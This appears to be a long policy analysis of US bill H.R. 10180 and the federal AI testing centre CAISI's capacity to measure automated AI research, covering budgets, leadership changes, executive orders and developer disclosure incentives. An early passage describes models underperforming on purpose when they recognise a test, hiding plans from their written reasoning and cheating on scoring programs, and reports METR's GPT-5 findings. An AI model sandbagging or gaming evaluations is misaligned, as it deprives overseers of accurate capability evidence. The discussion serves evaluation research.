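A model may look weak because the evaluators gave it poor tools. For this reason, METR chooses between several scaffolds and checks whether the agent ran out of tokens before finishing. NIST might test a single agent with simple tools while the developer runs large teams of agents on the same model with custom software. The score would then be for a much less capable system than the one doing the company's research. The bill doesn't require developers to share their internal tools, but NIST could ask for them in the memorandum.

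Cheating makes an agent look more capable than it is. An agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring program gets credit for work it hasn't done, and a tester who looks only at final scores won't notice.

A model might recognize a test and do badly on purpose, for instance because it reasons that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is the hardest problem to rule out. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

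Both checks depended on the developer's help. The first requires access to the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers, and even then it would fail if the model had learned to keep such plans out of that reasoning. If NIST wants to put much weight on a low score, it should ask for access to the reasoning and for a record of how the developer trained the model.

### The developers' own thresholds

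The large developers' safety policies call for stronger safeguards once AI reaches certain levels of research ability. The table gives the thresholds as of 2025.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | AI causes "dramatic acceleration", equal to two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
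| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI research is fully automated, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

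Most of these thresholds describe an effect on a company's research, so no test score can settle whether a model has reached them. A low score used to be good evidence that a model hadn't, because an agent that couldn't finish a one-day task clearly couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Models now pass such tasks, but a high score doesn't establish whether they can replace one, so the company has to look at its own pace of progress.

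People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its higher threshold. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. METR later estimated a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared that estimate with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic had told investors only that it might do so soon.

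The disagreement could result from different definitions. If AI caused about 80% of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is less than two. METR also measured the change against progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the 2025 policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The same company can be over or under the threshold depending on which baseline is used.

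Better access wouldn't necessarily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. NIST would have less evidence if it had only a capability test and whatever usage figures a company disclosed.

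### CAISI's guidance on evaluation

On November 24, CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift," which usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives February 22 as the deadline. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results.

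An uplift study measures how much a model helps researchers, whereas the bill concerns the model's ability to do AI research autonomously. A model could make researchers 30% faster by answering questions about code and still be unable to finish any project alone. An uplift study would also miss a model's ability to run whole projects if the participants used it only for small requests. Guidance on uplift would be more useful for NIST's broader assessment of trends, which could cover how much AI speeds up research in practice.

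Such studies are also getting harder to do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes randomized trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Developers began to hold back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. That made the results unreliable. AI researchers who rely on agents all day would probably be even more reluctant to work without them.

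A January 2026 CAISI draft on automated benchmark tests of language models is closer to what the bill needs, but it gives only general advice on running and reporting such tests. CAISI doesn't seem to have published a test of AI research ability that specifies the tasks, how long they take humans and what counts as success. It would have to write one or use an existing one, and METR's would be the obvious place to start.

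## Is the federal testing centre able to do this work?

CAISI could do a basic version of what the bill describes. It already tests unreleased models from the main American developers, and asking a company for its figures costs very little. But it has no permanent head, and with only about $15 million this year, it would struggle to pay for the long research tasks that testing the best models will soon require. It also has little control over how its results are used. Other officials stopped it from publishing reports on American models, and they made the government's biggest decisions about frontier AI in 2026 largely without it.

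### What the centre already does

NIST has announced testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, though the count doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was.

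Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards. With the safeguards on, a model may refuse to write code for a cyberattack, so evaluators can't tell whether it could. Removing safeguards matters less for testing AI research ability, since a model is unlikely to refuse to train a small language model. For that test, evaluators would mainly need other help, such as access to the model's written reasoning.

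The centre's recent work on Chinese models gives an idea of how it tests models and how quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and one week later the centre and its British counterpart published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

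A week is fast, but the test already existed and the two institutes ran only a small selection of their evaluations. CAISI took a month to assess another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and NIST (2026) published the assessment on July 17.

The network attack is much like a test of AI research ability, because in both an agent works alone on a long task and evaluators record how far it gets. CAISI's staff should therefore have most of the necessary skills. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff are widely considered among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

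CAISI seems to lack a set of AI research tasks and a reason to make them a priority. In March, slides from NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas, which covered spreading American AI at home and abroad, securing it, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China. A Director could include AI research automation under the last of these, but it isn't an obvious fit.

### Money and staff

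Published figures for the centre's budget differ because only some include a temporary loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million a year, the centre's regular funding from Congress. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. When the loan runs out, the centre's budget will return to $10 million a year unless Congress provides more.

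The UK AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI, with more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios are roughly consistent if CAISI's budget is $10 million in the first and $15 million in the second, which would put the British budget at roughly $80–90 million a year.

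AISI's work is also more visible than CAISI's. In July, AISI published results for two Chinese open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks and simulated networks. According to Transformer, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only moderate evidence that CAISI found less, because the companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported sensitive findings privately.

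Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct regulatory powers. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has a memorandum with the institute on sharing research and testing. If the institute agreed, using its research tasks would be a cheap way for NIST to start on the work in the bill.

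### Three heads in four months

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over the centre but resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

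The reason for Fall's departure is unclear. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been interim, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. But in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. Even if the official is right, the administration hadn't found a permanent director more than six months after removing Burns.

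For now, this arrangement would make the bill simpler to carry out, because the bill gives its powers to the NIST Director. Raman could decide in that role to assess AI research automation and then, as acting head of CAISI, tell the staff to do it. However, Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. A permanent CAISI director would have more time to set up new testing and argue for its funding.

### The halt in publication

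In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of June 9, says the pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

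CAISI's halt in publishing research seems to apply mainly to American models. The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was a little too broad, since CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the halt. But even its assessments of Chinese models became narrower. Khanna complained that they no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study these and publish results where appropriate.

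Members of both parties objected to the halt. On June 26, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. In his August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of the directors and the disappearance of the testing agreements from the department's website.

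There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. The case is weaker for AI research ability, where the public result could be as simple as the length of task a model can finish. Foreign competitors might still learn something from that, but METR already publishes similar figures.

H.R. 10180 would not lift the restriction, because it does not require publication. If current practice continued, NIST could collect evidence about self-improving AI for years without the public seeing any results for American models, which interest the sponsors most.

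### Closer to the White House

The centre's most senior staff may now answer to the officials who restricted it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report based on The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem.

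In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president's staff could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible, because expertise alone got CAISI little attention in 2026. Close links to the head of government also don't necessarily prevent a centre from publishing, since the British institute has such links and still publishes a lot.

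But Cairncross helped to order the publication halt, which gives the critics a fairly concrete reason to worry. President Trump has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The new arrangement will probably help the centre most on subjects the White House already cares about, such as hacking and competition with China. The White House might be less happy to hear that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If someone decided to withhold that finding, informal reporting would make it harder for Congress to find out who.

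### Who else decides on frontier models

The executive order behind the publication halt, which Trump signed on June 2, gave much of the government's work on frontier models to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a process for testing advanced models. They have to consult NIST, through the Commerce Secretary, but NIST doesn't lead any part of the process.

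The process works roughly like this:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA Director decides whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can choose to give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

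The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it also provides no new money.

All of this concerns hacking. A model could be very good at AI research and still fall below the threshold, though in practice the same few models tend to be among the best at both. The order doesn't ask any agency to find out how much of a laboratory's research a model could do, so the bill could still add something.

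Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA Director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The federation wants independent, federally funded research centres to assess the tests, and NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

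#### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still confidential. The White House does not seem to have published it since.

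The government and the companies don't have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI chose to say that it had submitted its Astra model, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were mostly left out.

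A Semafor columnist argues in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the secrecy matters less than critics suggest. Nobody can yet certify that an AI model is safe, the columnist says, and the main benefit of the reviews is to give the government early knowledge of hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good defence of keeping the test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which abilities the government tests for. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the framework includes AI research, or how much of the testing CAISI does.

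#### The action against Anthropic

In June the Commerce Department went well beyond voluntary testing. Brennan Center (2026) reports that the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, just after Anthropic released it. The government cited national security. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns.

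The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, took this action on a model that CAISI seems to have tested a few days before. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. Yet Transformer found that the evaluation had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others with access to the president. In July the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although it included the Commerce Department.

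Later in June, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Both cases are relevant to the complaint that a bill without penalties can't achieve anything. The government can act on what it learns about a model when senior officials want to, even where testing is voluntary. But CAISI has no power to act itself, and the officials who have that power may be persuaded by something other than its findings.

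Congress has had trouble working out who is responsible. On August 3, five Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, and to Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross, but not to anyone at NIST.

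#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, with none from the Commerce Department. It reports to the president and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

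The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report would be due around the beginning of February. If the report covers AI research automation, it could reach the president before Congress reintroduces H.R. 10180. CAISI's evaluations would be useful evidence for the report.

Members of the force are also following up on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are also encouraged to use internal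 teams and outside evaluators. One answer is that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. Under current law they can do much the same to CAISI, but CAISI at least doesn't depend on them for its income.

### H.R. 9363 and the centre's funding

If H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, becomes law, an administration could no longer abolish CAISI without going back to Congress, though it could still underfund or ignore the centre. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18 with four cosponsors, including House Science Committee chairman Brian Babin (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee approved it unanimously later that month.

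The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment after Babin promised to work on the amount later. The increase also faced a procedural obstacle because the bill already reached the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, according to Transformer.

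| Funding | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, regular appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI in 2026, with the loan | about $15 million |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, implied by the reported ratios | about $80–90 million |
| CAISI under Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

$20 million is only a third more than CAISI can spend this year. It is also only an authorization, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the money, the centre could do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale.

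A limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire might matter nearly as much as its funding. Obernolte proposed removing the limit and withdrew that amendment too. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and either move to another office in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. If CAISI left NIST, H.R. 10180 would need redrafting, because it gives its powers to the NIST Director.

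H.R. 9363 has one clear advantage over H.R. 10180 on AI research automation. It includes the committee's amendment on assessing trends in autonomous AI research, so it would give the centre both the task and some prospect of funding.

### More work on the same budget

H.R. 10180 would give NIST three kinds of work, with very different costs. Asking developers how they used AI would cost little, because a few analysts who understood the subject could write the questions, check the methods and compare the answers from five companies. An assessment of trends could also be fairly cheap if it relied on these answers and published research.

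The capability test is the expensive part. If it took one or two weeks per model, as METR's does, and CAISI kept to its past rate of about two evaluations a month, the test would keep a small team busy for most of the year. NIST would also have to keep making the tasks harder. In the earlier example, timing people on 50 tasks of 27 hours each would take nearly 3% of this year's budget, and tasks ten times as long would take about 27%. If METR's latest trend continues, testing the best models would require tasks of that length by late 2027, when CAISI's budget may be back to $10 million a year.

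Computing adds to the cost. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October. One person working at that rate would use up CAISI's entire $15 million in about 650 working days. Developers could cover much of this by giving evaluators free use of the model, but the experiments the model runs during a test also need chips.

CAISI can share some of the work with outside organisations. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. The benchmark has 600 questions, and Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government chose. However, the partnership began in February 2025, so its first benchmark took 20 months to appear.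 At METR's current estimate of the doubling time, the length of task that models can handle would grow almost fiftyfold in 20 months, so an AI research test that took as long to build could be too easy before anyone used it.

Without extra money, every hour CAISI spent on AI research would be an hour less for its work on hacking, biology, chemistry or Chinese models. The bill makes the AI research test a condition of every new pre-deployment memorandum but sets no minimum standard for the test. A short-staffed Director would therefore have a good reason to meet the requirement with a small existing test and return to the subjects the White House asks about.

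## Could developers avoid the bill's questions, and could it backfire?

A developer could avoid the questions by not signing a testing agreement with NIST, and one that did sign could answer with the figures that made it look best. The bill would backfire if its terms drove away a company that would otherwise have let NIST test its model for hacking or biological risks. Most big developers would probably sign anyway, because they already publish some of this information and want to stay on good terms with the government. The gap in the bill's coverage of internal use is more serious, because a model may do AI research inside a company for months before anyone outside tests it.

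Very few people have commented publicly on H.R. 10180. The announcements from the offices of Rep. George Whitesides and Rep. Pat Harrigan quote only the sponsors, as does MeriTalk's news report. No AI company or advocacy group seems to have published a position on the bill. By contrast, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act came with endorsements from the heads of two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. People may have stayed silent only because nobody expects a bill with one cosponsor to pass. The objections here therefore come from the bill's wording and from criticism of similar schemes.

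### Declining to sign

The most obvious weakness follows from the text. If a company refuses the terms, NIST loses the whole evaluation.

Suppose two invented companies, Tarn and Halden, are each deciding whether to let NIST test a new model. NIST has a 4% chance of finding a serious flaw that everyone else has missed. Fixing the flaw after release would cost $100 million, so the test is worth $4 million to each company. It also costs each company $1 million in staff time. Without the bill, each company expects to gain $3 million, so both agree to the test.

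Under the bill, the companies also have to consider the risk that their figures will leak to a rival. Each puts the chance at 2%. Tarn's figures are unremarkable, and a leak would cost it $50 million. Halden's main advantage is how it has automated its research, so a leak would cost it $250 million.

| | Tarn | Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the test | $4 million | $4 million |
| Staff time | −$1 million | −$1 million |
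| Expected cost of disclosure | −$1 million | −$5 million |
| Net value of signing | $2 million | −$2 million |

Tarn signs and Halden doesn't. NIST loses a hacking test it would have had without the bill, and gets no figures from Halden, the company that has automated the most. If NIST averaged the figures it did have, the industry would look less automated than it is.

The best reply is that a developer has to disclose its figures only if the Director asks for them. If Halden thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a request, its expected cost of disclosure falls to $1 million, and signing is worth $2 million. But if Halden is right about the odds, NIST will get Halden's figures for only about one model in five. If the Director reassures developers by making requests rare, the Director will also learn less.

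Real companies probably have less to fear than Halden. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published figures of the kind the bill covers. In June, OpenAI proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The same proposal would have overridden state AI laws, so OpenAI was also asking for something valuable in return. Still, OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse to answer NIST's questions on the subject now.

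Refusing could also annoy a government that has other ways to hold up a release, as Anthropic found in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in its plan for federal AI law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company facing such a delay might well want a good NIST evaluation to point to.

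On the other hand, companies have alternatives to NIST. The testing process that involves the National Security Agency covers hacking and doesn't include the bill's terms. Companies that signed September's White House accord can also point to the external audits they promised. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves room to make these steps law later, but for now they are voluntary too. Meta signed the accord and is not among the five developers whose testing agreements NIST has announced, so it could tell the public that outsiders check its work without ever having to accept the bill's terms.

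### Models that stay inside the company

If the bill's undefined term "pre-deployment" means before public release, the evaluation can come very late.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for research straight away, gives it to NIST in June and releases it in July. By June, the model has been helping build its successor for five months. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks the best models can handle grows by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. NIST could easily be testing the model when the company already has a better one.

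It is unclear whether the Director could read "deployment" to include internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the word that way in its plan, arguing that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before any customer has access to them. The sponsors' stated concern about hidden systems also supports a broad reading. But NIST has used "pre-deployment" to mean before public release, and a court would probably expect Congress to say so if it meant something else.

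The broad reading could also backfire. If a model counts as deployed once the company's own researchers start using it, the June test is no longer a pre-deployment evaluation, so NIST could sign an agreement for that test without either of the bill's terms. The terms would apply only to tests before any internal use, and companies have little reason to wait for NIST before trying out their own model.

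The broad reading has the advantage of covering models that a company uses but never plans to release, like the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. NIST could at least evaluate such a model before internal use began, whereas the ordinary reading leaves it outside the conditions altogether. It would be better still for Congress to drop "pre-deployment" and apply the terms to any agreement to test a model that the public can't yet use.

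The disclosure term partly makes up for this, because it covers the AI that helped build the model under test, which the developer may never have released. If a developer reported that AI had designed most of the experiments behind a new model, and no public model could do that, NIST could infer that the developer had a better model internally. But NIST would learn this only when the next model came up for testing.

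IFP wants companies to share a more direct measure, the difference in test results between the models they use internally and the ones they sell. NIST could ask for this too, but developers could object that the bill covers how much they used AI, not how good that AI was.

### Flattering figures

The company would calculate the figures itself, and the bill does not provide for an audit. Northlake, the invented company, could truthfully report anything from 15% to about 42% of its code as unreviewed.

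In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball imagines a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting its income, but investors couldn't check whether the number was right. Ball was writing about state laws on AI companies' safety policies, but the comparison applies at least as well to a company's estimate of its own unreviewed work.

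Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely mainly on measures that outsiders can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work, and would accept companies' own estimates only as a supplement. By contrast, two of the bill's three examples concern a company's estimate and how it made that estimate.

NIST could compare a developer's answer with the results of its own test, and the developer could be prosecuted for lying, so NIST would not depend entirely on the company's word. Suppose a developer says that AI did hardly any unsupervised research on its new model, but NIST finds that the model can run long experiments alone. NIST would then have good reason to ask more questions, though the developer could still be right, because an older, weaker AI may have helped build the model.

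The wording also gives companies a reason to measure less. A company can hand over an existing metric only if it keeps one, so a company that wanted to reveal less could stop keeping it. This seems unlikely for figures that managers or investors rely on. It is more plausible that a company's lawyers might advise it not to start tracking things that few companies measure yet, like the share of experiments that no person looks at.

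Proper audits would cost more than NIST can afford. Ball estimates that financial audit fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 0.10% is $50 million, more than three times what CAISI can spend this year. The developers could afford that, and they have already agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord. But the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The risks named in the accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so an auditor could easily ignore AI research.

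Elon Musk described the accord as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company assessing only its own work (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). By that standard, the disclosure part of H.R. 10180 is worse than the accord because each company would assess only its own work.

### Trade secrets

Companies might also worry about what happens to the information they hand over, because the bill has no confidentiality clause. Moran's bill on incident reporting includes protections for sensitive information.

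Existing law deals with most of this. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NIST could put that assurance in the memorandum. The Trade Secrets Act also allows a prison sentence of up to a year for a federal employee who leaks such information.

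Congress is the main exception. An agency can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress, and NIST has to keep its congressional committees informed. A member could bring up a company's figures in a public hearing. That would embarrass the company, but a percentage would be of little use to a rival.

Developers already give NIST access to unreleased models, from which a competitor would learn much more than from the share of code that AI wrote. IFP considers the commercial risk manageable even if companies publish this kind of data. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's level of automation outweighs the commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs.

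Confidentiality could lead companies to publish less, because the law protects information that its owner keeps private. Anthropic can't make the 90% figure in its prospectus secret again, but it might hesitate to publish its next measure. If NIST also kept the figures to itself, the public could know less than it does now.

### What happens after a worrying answer

If NIST found that a model could do most of a laboratory's research without help, the bill would not require NIST or the company to do anything about it.

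Critics have made this objection about federal testing in general. Hatheway, who was criticizing a White House plan in May, compares AI with medicine, where the law requires companies to run clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's framework. Hatheway also thinks CAISI's reliance on voluntary agreements leaves it open to industry influence, however good its tests are. Transformer points out that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

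Developers sometimes act on bad results even when no law requires it. On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing found it didn't meet safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Officials can also step in, as the Commerce Department did when it took action against Anthropic.

But this is less likely for AI research than for hacking or biology. Developers are trying to make models that are good at AI research, whereas a model that is good at helping people build weapons gives its developer a problem to fix. A federal test result showing skill at AI research might even impress investors. Officials who mainly want to stay ahead of China could also treat the result as a reason to go faster, and the bill would then have helped speed up what Whitesides wants to make safer.

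### The case for information first

One answer to these concerns is that nobody yet knows what the right response would be. Ball argues this in some detail in an essay that came out six months before the bill.

Ball first notes that little is known about the effects of automated AI research. At the low end, noticeably better models might arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the high end, companies might build superintelligence within a few months or a couple of years of starting to automate research in earnest. Even the low-end outcome would matter for policy, but a rule that suited one outcome could be a poor fit for the other.

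Ball also doubts that officials could write good safety standards for frontier models now, and thinks an attempt would probably make companies' practices worse. Better AI will change both what such standards can achieve and what people want from them as they learn more about the technology, so waiting has some value.

Ball doesn't want the government to simply trust the companies in the meantime. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to document catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, but neither law includes a way to actively check that companies follow their own policies. In February, within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the California law. People argued about the accusation online because there was no institution both sides trusted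 to settle it.

Ball proposes that private expert organisations, with federal oversight, check what the companies claim. These organisations could also report to the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. H.R. 10180 is similarly cautious in that it sets no safety standards. But it does not provide for checking the companies' claims, and it gives the monitoring to a government office, whereas Ball expects private bodies to be better at hiring experts and using new technology.

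Ball has an interest in the idea, as an adviser to an institute for AI verification and a small shareholder in an AI insurance start-up. But Ball acknowledges in the essay that it could fail if the verifiers got too close to the industry or the checks turned into box-ticking. NIST's test could also turn into box-ticking.

IFP takes a similar position. It wants companies to publish much more about how they automate research, but it opposes requiring this by law and would reserve mandates for things like risk management and incident reports. IFP also wants CAISI to plan how to use the information, by working out in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable and what should happen if a company reaches one, such as moving staff and computing power into safety research. H.R. 10180 could supply some of the measurements for such a plan, but it doesn't require anyone to write one.

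Agreeing on such a plan would be hard today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop guidance with AI companies and researchers, reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. This lack of consensus is a decent argument for starting with measurement.

### The case against waiting

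Waiting is risky because AI research may speed up in the meantime. Suppose NIST collects figures for a year and Congress takes another year to pass a law. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that the best models can handle would grow about a hundredfold in those two years, so Congress would be regulating models very different from the ones NIST first measured.

Estimates of the speed-up from AI have already become outdated within months. In a February comment on Ball's essay, a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the overall speed-up at less than 50%. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since METR studied one company and had access to its internal data. Still, a policy based on the February figure would have needed revising within the year.

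Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees with Ball that nobody knows whether automated research will keep accelerating or stall, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It thinks disclosure has to be mandatory and uniform because the evidence that could settle the question is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private. It adds that as automation grows, people oversee less of the research, so the need for a reporting system increases while the time left to set one up shrinks. The group was still pushing for required disclosure in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

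The group also wants the government to be able to halt dangerous work in an emergency. According to Baeza Garcia, the House "kill switch" bill from July would also let the government restrict or shut down risky models. Such powers would address Hatheway's complaint about reviews without consequences, but officials could use them badly if they didn't understand the model.

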